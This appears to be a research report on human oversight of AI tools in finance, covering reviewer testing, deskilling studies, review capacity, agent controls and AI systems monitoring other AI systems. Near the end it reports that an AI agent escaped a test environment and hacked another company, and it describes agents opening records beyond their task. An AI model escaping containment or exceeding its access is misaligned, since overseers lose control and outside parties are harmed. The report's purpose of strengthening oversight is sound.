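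For low-impact tools, Jersey FSC suggests an entry in a register, an owner, basic checks on the supplier and the data, guidance for users, a test before use and a periodic review. A tool that tidies the minutes of internal meetings needs nothing more. But the guidance makes an exception for productivity tools that affect regulated activity, customer outcomes, confidential data or regulatory submissions. A tool that drafts mortgage recommendations affects customers, so the broker can shorten the paperwork but must still check whether its advisers catch errors.

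A partner could take ten old cases, put an error in five, and ask an adviser to review all ten. An adviser who finds all five errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 57%, so this test can reveal a serious weakness but cannot prove much skill. The partner should also recheck a few accepted recommendations each month. If the partner is the only other person who knows mortgages, the firm could exchange test cases with another broker, after removing the customers' details.

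The European Commission advises that relying on the supplier's instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, might be "ineffective and insufficient", according to the version of its advice on the website of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The broker should ask the vendor:

- Which model does the product use, and how much notice will we get before it changes?
- What errors did you find when you tested it on mortgage cases, and can we see examples?
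- Can we see the source for each claim and export the original output with its date and version?
- Can we switch off new AI features until we have tested them?
- Will you tell us about serious errors that other customers find?
- What happens to our work if the service is unavailable?

Jersey FSC gives an example of the last problem, in which a firm's document-checking tool goes down but the firm carries on accepting customers as normal. Nobody notices the possible warning signs that the tool would have found. A reviewer may not notice the gap, because a case that the tool never checked looks the same as one with no warnings. The broker needs a rule that pauses unchecked cases or sends them for a full manual check.

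Some banks request standard vendor disclosures called "AI cards", but the FSB notes that existing disclosures are generally not tailored to finance and may not cover how to use the product safely. A small customer may get no answers from the vendor, but it can still read the release notes and run the same ten cases through the tool every month. If the kinds of error change, the product may have changed. If a vendor won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing, restricting the tool to lower-risk work or supervising it more closely. If none of these reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the firm may decide not to use the tool.

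### The paperwork objection

One objection is that keeping the record will become paperwork. The FSB contrasts meaningful oversight with the "tick-the-box" kind. If 40 analysts each spend 24 minutes a day on the log, it takes 16 hours a day, or roughly the time of two full-time employees. Those employees might prevent more errors by reviewing memos. An AI tool can also write plausible reasons for a review that nobody carried out, so a tidy log is weaker evidence of review than it used to be.

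The usual recommendation is that the record should contain performance results, because a training certificate can't show a firm that a particular employee overlooks missing loans. But test results provide very little evidence of competence if the firm reuses the same memos every year and everyone scores 20 out of 20. Managers may also prefer an easy test because a regulator or a court might one day read a poor score.

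A record is worth keeping if it changes who does what. The review software could check the record before assigning a memo, and block Marsh from being assigned a memo on a £7m loan or one from version 5.0. The bank could also use the errors in its log to build the next test. If no record has led to a restriction, a retest or extra practice for several years, either every reviewer is excellent or nobody is using the records. When time is short, the bank should cut the long descriptions of training before the test result or the limits of authority.

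### Privacy and fairness

Test scores and review logs are personal data and can damage someone's career. Before the first test, a firm should tell staff what it will record, who will see it and whether it could affect their pay or job. Reid needs to know which errors Marsh missed, but most of Marsh's colleagues need to know only what she may approve.

Staff should be able to see their own results and challenge them. *Record keeping*, a page in a UK compliance manual, states that a firm must not prevent employees from obtaining a copy of the records it keeps about them. Challenges also improve the test, since Marsh may be able to show that a memo she flagged, which the test treated as correct, contained an error.

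Firms have to balance the long retention periods against data minimisation, which the Jersey FSC describes as collecting only the personal data needed for a specific purpose and keeping it no longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to keep the dated result and the limits for the full period, but delete Marsh's individual answers once the time for challenging them has passed. Minute-by-minute records of her clicks would be hard to justify, because they are poor evidence of how well she reviews.

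Raw comparisons between reviewers can be unfair. An analyst who gets the most complicated borrowers will probably miss more errors than a colleague with simple ones, and someone who uses a screen reader may need longer to search badly scanned accounts. The bank should give everyone a comparable test, make reasonable adjustments, and avoid ranking people whose scores differ by one or two errors. If it buys an AI system to monitor and evaluate its reviewers, that system will generally also be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the bank will need competent people to oversee it.

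## How do staff keep their expertise when AI does the work?

A credit analyst who writes annual memos by hand has to copy several years of a borrower's accounts into a spreadsheet. For the invented chain of shops, the analyst would have typed "property exit costs" in one column, "store closures" in the next and "restructuring" in the last, and might well have wondered why a one-off cost kept appearing. Analysts learned a lot from this copying, although nobody planned it as training, and the AI tool now does it for them.

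Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who no longer practise it because a machine does the work. It threatens a lender who wrote memos for ten years and now only reviews them. A graduate who joins after the tool arrives never acquires the skill. The lender may need only some practice to recover it, while the graduate needs teaching and may not know what they are missing. The firm can also overlook the graduate's lack of skill for longer, since its senior staff can still handle the difficult cases until they retire.

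### Seven years of automated accounting

The most detailed case comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed its staff after they had lost the ability to do one of their core tasks.

The task was to account for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery, which lose value over time. In that country, a company's accounts and its tax return can treat this loss of value differently. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and deducts €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but €25,000 on its tax return. An accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does this for several years, the mismatch becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learned mostly from experience.

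In 2008 the firm bought software for the task. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest and produced a report that looked like the tax office's form. The software rarely made mistakes, and its supplier updated it when the law changed. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

The accountants gradually stopped thinking about the work the software did. They sent the reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked a question, one of them pasted in the software's suggested answer. Explanations of the calculations were available in the software, but the accountants rarely opened them. The firm sent one accountant to outside courses and had that person teach the others, but another accountant often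 stopped listening because the software already handled the rules. Outside courses were optional for everyone else, and the firm never tested what they knew.

Nobody noticed the loss because the reports were still correct and the team had more time for other work.

In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify its IT. The managers did not realise how much the old software had been doing. The accountant who had attended the courses disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software did this or that anybody needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to reconstruct the figures.

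The accountants then had to relearn the task. They studied old client files and tax law, worked backwards from the software's spreadsheets and held workshops on example cases. This time, the managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the team's skills were clearly improving, and the firm began to automate some of the repetitive work again. The accounting manager still considered the old software very useful and thought complacency had left his team unprepared, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024).

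The team's experienced accountant had forgotten how to do the task, and two colleagues who joined around the time the software arrived had never learned the task's finer points.

The study relies on people's memories, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. The researchers could not measure skill before and after. The software also followed fixed rules and was nearly always right, unlike a language model that drafts credit memos. A less reliable tool might keep reviewers in practice, because they have to correct it. But if reviewers do lose the skill, the tool's mistakes will start reaching clients while it is still in use. The accountants' problem appeared only after the firm removed the software.

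### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the graduate's problem directly, though with programmers. They asked 52 people to complete two short tasks using a software library that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without using AI.

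The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The researchers think people learned this skill by running into errors and having to fix them. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI.

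Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and took only a few minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able participants may have asked better questions. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so a junior analyst probably won't learn much by retyping an AI-drafted memo.

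The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants had no professional reason to remember the library. The result suggests that a junior accountant could complete a first lease calculation with AI and understand it less well than a colleague who struggled through it without AI. It can't show whether the gap would last for years, or whether a similar gap would appear in judgement about borrowers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial interest in this result.

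Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with junior analysts, auditors or bankers. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science, but their new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite older research suggesting that even very experienced auditors can lose knowledge if they rely heavily on decision software. Choi and Xie's study of accountants compared juniors with seniors but doesn't show whether the software changed what the juniors learned.

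### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

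This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they use AI.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

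| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it started. However, the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, such as a drop of about a quarter in their odds of finding a growth. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

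Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, but the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people work without it again.

The bigger difference for finance is that a credit analyst who receives a finished memo from AI may no longer do any of the analysis. A doctor using AI still moves the camera and watches the screen, and so keeps practising most of the skill. Analysts' skill could therefore fade more than doctors', but neither study measured this.

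### Which skills can lapse?

Few people want accountants to go back to adding long columns by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills become obsolete, as changing gears does for drivers of automatic cars, and that maintaining such skills takes time from learning more useful ones. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen considers the loss of skill a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they don't understand well enough.

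Whether staff still understand the work is a better test than whether the tool is reliable. The fixed-asset software was very reliable, but the accountants were signing reports they could not explain. Someone who divides with a calculator usually still knows why they are dividing and roughly what the answer should be.

AI might also help juniors learn faster. They can ask it basic questions at any hour without feeling foolish. Because it drafts memos so quickly, a junior could in principle study several borrowers in the time it used to take to write about one. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors who were already good at finding growths improved faster at unassisted work after AI arrived, while weaker doctors showed no significant change. The stronger doctors might have improved anyway over three years. If the pattern is real, though,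 AI would most help juniors who already have a foundation, and firms would still have to provide that foundation.

For a reviewer of credit memos, the skills might divide like this:

| Skill | Experienced reviewer | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the result from the accounts | Keep practising | Learn without the tool |
| Judging whether a cost will recur | Keep practising | Learn with a senior colleague |
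| Knowing which calculations and entries the tool makes | Refresh when the tool changes | Do the whole process by hand a few times |
| Noticing what a memo leaves out | Keep practising | Learn by writing complete memos |
| Copying figures into a spreadsheet | Can lapse | Do it for a few months |
| Formatting and polishing the text | Can lapse | Can mostly skip |

The fifth row is the easiest to get wrong, because a skill can be worth learning even if the person will later stop using it. An experienced lender can safely stop copying figures from a company's accounts, but a junior who has never done it may not know where to look for the awkward ones.

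A firm also needs a few people who can do the whole task without the AI tool, in case it fails or the supplier withdraws it. The accounting firm had relied on one person, who left just when the others needed help.

### Remedies

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues left the question of how firms can prevent the loss to future research. No trial seems to have tested any of the following remedies on people who review AI output in finance, though some have indirect support.

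**Periodic work without the tool.** The accountants recovered their skill by doing the work by hand, which suggests that practice can restore it. But occasional practice may not prevent its loss. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their procedures (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI caused their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

Writing memos by hand also takes a lot of time. If each of 40 reviewers spends one day a month on it, the bank loses 480 working days a year, or the work of more than two full-time employees. A monthly two-hour exercise on the difficult parts, such as estimating the borrower's cashflow and deciding which costs will recur, would take about 128 days a year. That seems a better use of the time, because an experienced reviewer gains little from practising the formatting.

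The bank would have to make sure that people work unaided, because a busy analyst has at least as much reason to cheat as the participants did in the pilots for Shen and Tamkin's experiment. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

A junior could write the main analysis before seeing the AI's version, then explain each difference between the two to a senior colleague. Shen and Tamkin found that people who worked without AI learned more, which supports writing the analysis first. They did not test whether seeing an AI version afterwards adds anything. It might help by showing the junior straight away what they had missed, but it might also teach them to defer to whichever draft sounds more professional.

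A bank could ask juniors to draft every memo themselves before seeing the tool's version for their first six months, and then one memo in four once they reliably find errors in tests. It could test this method by randomly assigning new juniors to draft first or to start from the tool's version, and comparing how many planted errors each group finds a year later.

Analysts could rotate through jobs where people still do most of the analysis, such as renegotiating loans with borrowers in trouble. There they would see loans that had gone bad even though the memos had looked fine. The accounting firm would also have benefited from having several people take turns as its fixed-asset expert. Nobody seems to have tested rotation as a remedy for deskilling. One drawback is that a reviewer who moves from shops to farms has to learn the new subject before reviewing memos on it.

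When a senior corrects a junior's review, they could add a sentence explaining why. "Store closures appear in all three years, so don't add them back" teaches the junior more than a changed number does. Practice with feedback has improved people's use of AI in other experiments, mostly with pictures, so explaining corrections has better support than rotation. But explanations only help if people read them. The fixed-asset software offered explanations for seven years, and the team leader later admitted that his staff should have used them more. To check whether the junior understood an explanation, the senior could ask them to apply the same reasoning to another borrower.

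Finance has long trained people through **apprenticeship under a senior reviewer**. An experienced colleague can teach things that are hard to write down, such as how to tell when a borrower's answer is too smooth. Shen and Tamkin did not compare AI help with human help, so their experiment doesn't show how much better a good teacher would be. After 2015, the accounting firm switched to having team members try to solve problems among themselves first, with the team leader helping only when they got stuck. That gives juniors practice struggling with problems, provided somebody eventually checks their answers.

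Apprenticeship takes up the time of a firm's most expensive staff, and the firm may not benefit for years. If an AI tool lets a bank manage with half as many junior analysts, the bank will save money this year. It may find out only in the 2030s that it has too few experienced lenders to review the tool's work.

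## When is a competent reviewer not enough?

A reviewer who does well in tests can still let errors through at work, for reasons that more training won't fix. They may have too little time, or no access to the document that would expose the error. They may spot the error but have no power to stop the output, or have good reasons to keep quiet. Some tools also act before anybody can check them, or do the task better than the reviewer does.

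### Too little time

The FSB's draft describes a large international insurer whose sales staff email clients' details to its underwriters, who assess the risk of covering each client. The underwriters used to send back a preliminary assessment within a day for simple cases and within two or three days for complex ones. An AI tool now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it. About 4,000 requests arrive each month.

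The FSB doesn't report how long a review takes. If each takes 15 minutes, 4,000 reviews a month take 1,000 hours, the work of about seven full-time staff at 140 hours each. The tool writes all the drafts in 50 hours, so how quickly the sales staff get an answer depends mostly on the reviewers.

Suppose the insurer can spare only 250 hours. The table assumes that 5% of the drafts are wrong (200 a month), that a reviewer with 15 minutes per draft catches 75% of errors, and that the riskiest quarter of the drafts contains half of the errors.

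| Method | Hours | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every draft | 1,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Review the riskiest 1,000 | 250 | 75 | 125 |
| Review a random 1,000 | 250 | about 38 | about 162 |

The insurer could also spread its 250 hours over all 4,000 drafts, or less than four minutes each. This would catch more errors than reviewing the riskiest quarter only if reviewers still found more than 37.5% of the errors. They might do that for wrong dates, but probably not for errors that require reading a medical history.

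Reviewing every draft still misses 50 errors. If the insurer reviews only the riskiest quarter, a new kind of error could continue for months in the drafts it considers safe. The insurer also has to consider which errors would be noticed without review. An underwriter will probably notice an overly favourable assessment when the client formally applies, but if an assessment is too harsh, the salesperson may take the client to another insurer and nobody will find out. The riskiest quarter should therefore include the harsh assessments.

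Random sampling catches the fewest errors, but it can be used to estimate the tool's overall error rate. A fault that affects 1% of drafts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 200. A fault that affects 0.1% of drafts has an 18% chance, although it would occur about four times a month. Reviewing the riskiest 800 drafts and a random 200 of the rest is a sensible compromise, and it also takes 250 hours.

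### No access to the evidence

If the review screen shows the draft but not the salesperson's email, the underwriter can judge whether the assessment is reasonable but can't see that the tool changed the client's age from 45 to 54.

Sometimes the firm itself lacks the evidence a reviewer needs. GFMA (2026), a trade body for banks and other capital-market firms, told the FSB that AI vendors know much more about their products than the firms using them do, and that those firms may lack the bargaining power to get better terms. GFMA's members would benefit if vendors bore more of the responsibility, but the FSB also found that banks often have little information about a vendor's training data or model.

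A competent reviewer is least likely to be enough when the fault lies in which factors the model uses. Better Markets (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle a case with the Massachusetts Attorney General. The lender's model used the default rate among each college's former students, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even if they had strong credit. A loan officer who saw only the final score might have noticed that it was low for someone with good credit, but could not have found out why.

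A manager can take half an hour to test whether a reviewer has the documents they need. The manager picks three claims from a recent AI output and asks the reviewer to prove each one with the documents they normally have. If the reviewer can't, the firm should supply the missing documents or stop calling the review an accuracy check.

### No authority or incentive to object

At 15 minutes each, an underwriter can review about 27 drafts in a working day. Suppose rejecting a draft takes another half hour, because the underwriter has to explain the problem to a salesperson who wants the assessment right away. Each rejection then adds the time of two reviews, so an underwriter who rejects three drafts can review only 21 that day. A target of 27 would reward underwriters for overlooking errors.

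The insurer could count each rejection as three drafts, which matches the time it takes. It would then have to check a sample of rejections, because some reviewers might reject good drafts to meet the target.

The insurer can check whether reviewers have real authority by looking at the last 20 drafts they rejected. If a sales manager sent out half of them unchanged, the reviewers are only giving advice. People are also often reluctant to report that their own project is failing, and the FSB suggests that a tool's designers should not be the ones who monitor it after launch.

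### Tools that act too fast

The FSB's draft describes a bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day and uses an agent to propose fraud rules. People would need over 22,000 hours a day to look at every signal for one second. The analysts who approve the rules can instead test each rule on last month's payments to see how many honest customers it would have blocked.

AI agents that act on their own are harder to control. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the FSB warned that the risks can "materialise at great speed" and that staff may not notice or be able to intervene quickly. Better Markets considers speed the most distinctive risk of agents. It cites a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025, when simultaneous selling by algorithms set off about $19.3 billion of forced sales and wiped out about 1.6 million accounts within an hour. The crash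 is evidence of how fast automated losses can spread, though it doesn't show that AI agents caused them.

Suppose an agent wrongly sends a £500 payment every second, and a person stops it after ten minutes. By then it has sent 600 payments, worth £300,000. The money has gone even if the person knew immediately that the payments were wrong.

For such agents, the main protection has to be in place before they start. The FSB suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems and requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. If only payments over £10,000 need approval, an agent can still send 100 payments of £9,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the hourly total.

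Better Markets would go further and presume that an agent handling customers' money should not have full autonomy unless the firm can justify it. That seems reasonable, since customers can't see how much freedom the firm has given the agent.

### Does human oversight give false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm does. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

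Green's argument applies only partly to finance. A reviewer who can compare a figure with a company's accounts has a better chance of catching an error than an official who has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a firm can make the same mistake as the agencies he describes if it approves a weak tool because a human will check its output.

According to Alexander, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB also think human checks on individual outputs are not enough to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, as firms did before they had the technology. At the insurer, somebody would then be responsible for the emails that go into the tool, the drafts it produces, the number of reviewers and what happens to rejected drafts.

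Defenders of human review can reply that it still catches errors. Under the assumptions above, full review stops 150 wrong assessments a month. They can also say that review establishes who is responsible, because a customer or regulator knows who approved the output.

The point about responsibility is weaker. If the insurer gives a reviewer four minutes per draft, naming that reviewer as responsible may blame the wrong person, since a manager chose the workload. Better Markets proposes a named senior owner for every high-risk use, who can't pass the responsibility to a vendor and remains responsible even if nobody can explain the tool's decision. A firm can name such an owner whether or not anybody reviews every output.

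GFMA asks the FSB not to imply that every use needs human oversight. It argues that automated controls and independent testing may work better for low-risk internal uses than manual steps that add nothing. GFMA's members would save money this way, but their argument is reasonable for a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

A firm can ask whether it would still use the tool if the reviewer caught no errors. The insurer might, because its assessments are preliminary and a formal application follows. If so, review is a worthwhile extra. A bank probably wouldn't let a tool approve large payments if the reviewer caught nothing, so it is relying on the reviewer and needs to know how many errors that person catches.

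### Using a second AI to check the first

A second AI tool could check all 4,000 of the insurer's drafts and send the suspicious ones to a person. The FSB calls this "AI-in-the-loop" and thinks firms may need it as they use AI for more tasks. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits*, some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge".

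Suppose the second tool flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 540 drafts, of which 160 are wrong. The underwriters need 135 hours to review them and catch 120 errors, so 80 pass. This is much better than reviewing the riskiest quarter and takes about half the time.

The result depends on the two tools making different mistakes. If the second tool can't detect half of the errors because it makes them too, it flags only 80 wrong drafts. The underwriters catch 60 of these, and 140 errors pass. The number of flags also falls from 540 to 460, so a manager might think the drafts have improved.

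Two AI models could realistically make the same error, because they may have learned from similar text or because the file is missing a page that both need. In the spreadsheet tests described earlier, seven agents all gave the same wrong figure. The FSB says comparing outputs is most helpful when the other system uses different data or methods. For the insurer, that might be a simple program that recalculates each client's age from their date of birth. The program wouldn't misread a medical history as a model might, though it couldn't assess one either.

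A medium-sized bank in the FSB's draft found that its credit tool matched manual review in every test case at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud. That is encouraging, but the FSB doesn't report how many cases the bank tested or whether the tool and the reviewers missed the same problems.

Somebody also has to check the second tool, and a third tool would need checking too. Planting known errors helps, but the firm can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. An underwriter should therefore also check a random sample of the drafts that the second tool passed, working from the original emails. A sample of 200 would contain about two errors if the tools make different mistakes and about seven if they share half of their mistakes.

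### What people need to know to supervise agents

Suppose the insurer now lets an agent send preliminary assessments without approval. The underwriters spend less time correcting drafts and more time deciding what the agent may do. The FSB calls this "human-in-command".

An underwriter setting limits on an AI agent might let it handle healthy clients under 50 and require approval for anybody with a heart condition. An experienced underwriter would also require approval for clients who don't mention a heart condition but take a drug that doctors prescribe almost entirely for one, a rule that a software engineer probably wouldn't think of.

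If the underwriters sample only clients who went on to apply, they will miss those whom a harsh assessment drove away. They also need to sample cases the agent treated as routine, because it may have failed to recognise a difficult one.

The FSB suggests watching for agents that search databases they don't need or open customer records too widely. To notice this in the logs, a reviewer has to know what the task requires. For example, a life insurance assessment needs a medical history but doesn't normally need a list of the client's card payments.

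A firm can stop an agent more easily if it has agreed the conditions beforehand. If severe errors normally affect one assessment in 500, the chance of finding three or more in a random sample of 200 is below 1%. The insurer could decide that if it finds that many, the agent will no longer send assessments without approval. The agent could go back to writing drafts for approval, which resembles the gradual return to human control that the FSB describes. However, about 190 drafts would then arrive each working day, so the insurer needs enough underwriters to review them.

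An AI agent must not be able to interfere with the control that stops it. CNA reports that regulators grew more concerned after an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

These decisions may become harder as agents work alone for longer. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that can run for hours. However, the bank's chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. If an agent works for three hours, it makes sense for a reviewer to check its choice of documents early and its conclusions before it acts on them.

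A firm could test these skills by giving staff a log that contains an unnecessary search, or several weeks of results in which errors slowly increase, and asking what they would do and when. Planting errors in finished memos doesn't test most of these skills.

### When the tool is better than the reviewer

On some tasks, a reviewer's corrections make the results worse. Suppose a loan officer reverses 100 of a model's loan decisions, 70 of which were right. The officer has corrected 30 errors and introduced 70. Something similar may have happened in the medical trial in which the AI alone scored higher than the clinicians who used it.

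The officer can still help by supplying facts the model doesn't have, such as that a café's sales halved last spring because the council closed the street for roadworks. The officer may also notice that the file contains the debts of someone else with the same name. A bank could let officers reverse a decision only if they can point to a missing fact, a wrong input or a type of borrower the model wasn't built for.

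The bank should then check whether the reversals were right, but it can do this only when an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, because it will eventually learn whether the borrower repays. It never learns whether the applicants an officer turned down would have repaid, so too much caution can go unnoticed for years.

Customers may have information that the officer lacks and that was never entered into the model. The FSB lists a customer's right to challenge an AI-assisted decision among the common forms of human oversight. An officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the model can still hear an appeal, obtain a missing document and run the model again with the right information.

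People also have to decide whether the model is predicting the right thing. It may correctly predict that a borrower will repay, but the loan can still harm a borrower who has to skip rent to do so. Better Markets warns that instant AI approval can make it very easy to give people credit they can't afford. An experienced lender can argue for an affordability check even if the model predicts defaults better than the lender does.

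If reviewers have no extra information and their reversals are usually wrong, the bank should stop asking them to approve every decision. It could spend those hours on appeals and random samples instead.
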